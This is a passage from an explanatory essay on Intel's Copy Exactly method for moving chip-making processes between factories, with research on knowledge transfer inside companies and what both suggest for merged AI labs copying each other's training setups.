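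Rival AI labs that merged would bring together experienced people who want to build something new. The second shift is a good analogy for handing over an existing training run, but the new cars are closer to the merged lab starting its next run. A larger model of the same kind might benefit from most of the earlier experience, like a new generation in the same product family, but a lab's first model trained to reason might benefit from much less.

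### Why Intel's transfers lost yield

Intel's task was harder than adding a shift, because it developed each new chip-making process at one site and then had to start it up in other factories, with other machines and staff. Factories make many chips at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer, and the yield is the share of those chips that work.

In the 1980s, Intel's yield dropped predictably every time a new technology moved from development to manufacturing, and then slowly recovered. Staff called this the "Intel U" after its shape on a graph, according to Intel (1998). Intel's competitors had higher yields and moved new technologies into production faster.

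Intel's engineers were partly causing the problem. When they moved a process, they also tried to improve it, with newer equipment, a different supplier or settings that suited the receiving factory. This had worked well enough when processes were simpler. But in one generation of chips, with features about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, two factories that had made many changes needed months of emergency work to catch up. Each factory was in effect learning the same lessons alone. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, blames "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output in that generation. In the next generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and it took about a year to get equivalent yields.

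The changes were risky because nobody knew which details mattered. As features got smaller, even the air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water began to affect the chips. The length of a cooling hose once had a catastrophic effect, much as the length of an electrical lead did in the TEA laser.

### Copy Exactly

Intel developed a method called Copy Exactly for chips with half-micron features. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process or how people ran it, unless an exact copy was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming competitive benefit. They copied the development factory's suppliers, training methods and plumbing, including the diameter of the pipes and even the number of bends in them. They had to make exceptions, for instance in Europe, where the electricity supply has a different voltage and frequency.

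Intel would not accept a pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line than the original, even if the pressure was the same. The two pumps might give the same result under ideal conditions, but nobody could guarantee that they would when the equipment was old or the pressure was changing.

To check a copy, engineers compared the new factory with the original at four levels:

1. the inputs to each machine, such as gas flow, temperature and pressure
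2. the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film
3. small test structures built from several steps
4. the finished chips

They used statistical tests at each level and moved on only when the two factories matched. If they didn't, the engineers had to find the cause, and Intel told them not to compensate by adjusting something else. Suppose a film comes out too thick because a chamber is slightly too hot. An engineer could correct the thickness by shortening the step, but the film would still have formed at the wrong temperature, and it might crack months later for a reason nobody had measured.

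Copying everything also makes it easier to find faults. If a new factory differs from the old one in 40 ways and a fault depends on two of them together, there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs to consider, compared with one pair if there are only two differences. In one half-micron transfer, the thin metal lines on the chips had a subtle defect. The engineers reviewed the few exceptions they had allowed, looked for copying errors, and narrowed the cause to two possibilities. Within a week they found it was a typing error in one machine's settings. Intel thought the traditional approach would have taken many weeks.

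Two new factories then matched the development line's yield from the start, and all three improved together. By the time features had shrunk to a quarter of a micron, Intel regarded this as routine. Gasser also reports higher output in three generations that used the method. These are Intel's own accounts, and the company was improving other parts of its manufacturing at the same time. But Intel was comparing the results with its own earlier transfers, and the later processes were harder to copy, so the method probably explains much of the improvement.

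### What exact copying costs

Many of Intel's engineers disliked the method. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel executive recalls announcing it to a meeting of 21 people. When they asked if they could vote, he said yes, but that he had 22 votes. He admits that the method drove many of his staff "nuts" because they thought they should be able to adjust each factory to suit local conditions.

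Their objection was reasonable. Universities and employers reward engineers for improving things, and a student who copies is cheating. Under Copy Exactly, an engineer with a better idea had to persuade a committee, and all the factories then adopted the change together, normally within a week, so an improvement that one factory could have made that afternoon had to wait until the others were ready. Exact copying also preserves steps that serve no purpose, like the laser builders' needless precision in making electrodes.

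For this reason, Intel limited the method to moving finished processes and warned against using it during development, when engineers need to try new things. Once a factory was producing steadily, its engineers could also take the lead in improving the process.

Copying a process also seems easier than copying the ability to improve it. Another manufacturer set up a production line to run scientific experiments on its process, and productivity rose enormously. The company organised three lines in other plants the same way, but they did not get similar gains. Researchers who studied the lines suggested that it helped to have managers who supported the work and staff with varied enough knowledge to solve problems that crossed departments. Similarly, an AI lab that copied its partner's code perfectly might still be worse at finding the next improvement.

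### What holds up transfers within a company

Intel could order its factories to cooperate, but it still needed committees, audits and an executive with 22 votes. In a 1996 study, Gabriel Szulanski looked at 122 attempts to transfer a successful practice within a company. He used 271 questionnaires from eight companies to test which conditions were associated with a difficult transfer.

Szulanski found that three things hindered the transfer of a practice between units more than poor motivation did: the receiving unit lacked the background to absorb the practice, nobody was sure why it worked, or the two units had a strained relationship. Managers often blame motivation, for example when a department hoards what it knows or refuses to use anything invented elsewhere.

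Leading AI labs should do well on the first of these, because their staff already train large models. The second is the problem Intel had with its cooling hose, and it is also common in model training. For example, Marin's engineers could not tell which of Meta's settings had kept Llama 3 stable. The third would depend on how the merger came about, and two labs that had spent years poaching each other's staff would start badly.

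Szulanski's finding about motivation may not fully apply to rivals, because he studied transfers between units of the same company. His data included only transfers that somebody had at least begun, so it would have missed any department so unwilling to share that nobody tried. People answering a questionnaire may also find it easier to say that a practice was hard to understand than to admit they didn't want it.

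### Exact copying in an AI lab

In one respect, copying is far easier for an AI lab than it was for Intel, because the lab can duplicate its code, settings and training text in hours, including details that nobody has noticed. It can also adapt Intel's tests. A team that has copied its partner's training stack could first check that both copies read the same text in the same order, then compare the numbers after a single training step, then the loss curves of a small model, and finally the test scores of a finished one.

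Comparing the final scores first would be quicker but riskier. An early check of the starting weights would have exposed Hugging Face's faulty splitting code before the full run began. Intel's rule against compensating adjustments would also help. If the copied run is less stable than the original, an engineer may be tempted to lower the learning rate, which could hide an error in the order of the training text.

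Copying gets harder when the machines differ. Chips of different designs may add up numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so two correct copies can give increasingly different results during a long run. Engineers would again have to judge how much difference is harmless, though they could get some idea by repeating a small run several times on each kind of chip and seeing how much the results vary.

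The original would also go out of date quickly. Intel wanted an identical process because it was preparing its factories to make the same chips in large numbers. A leading lab may change its chips, training text and goals within a few months, and its next model has to be better than the last. If a team took three months to copy its partner's whole system, part of the copy might already be obsolete.

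Intel also had one development line that every other factory copied. Two merging labs would each have their own training stack, and people on both sides would probably believe theirs was better. If one team adopts the other's stack, it can start work soon, but the merged lab gets nothing from the stack it abandons. If the lab combines the two stacks, it is doing development work, and Intel advised against exact copying for that kind of work.

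A merged lab could still start with an exact copy. Both teams could reproduce one recent small model without changing anything, then add parts of the second lab's method one at a time so that faults would be easy to trace. The second lab's engineers would have to work with a recipe they considered inferior until their own ideas were added. Intel's engineers had the same complaint, but they were less likely to receive very lucrative offers from rivals.
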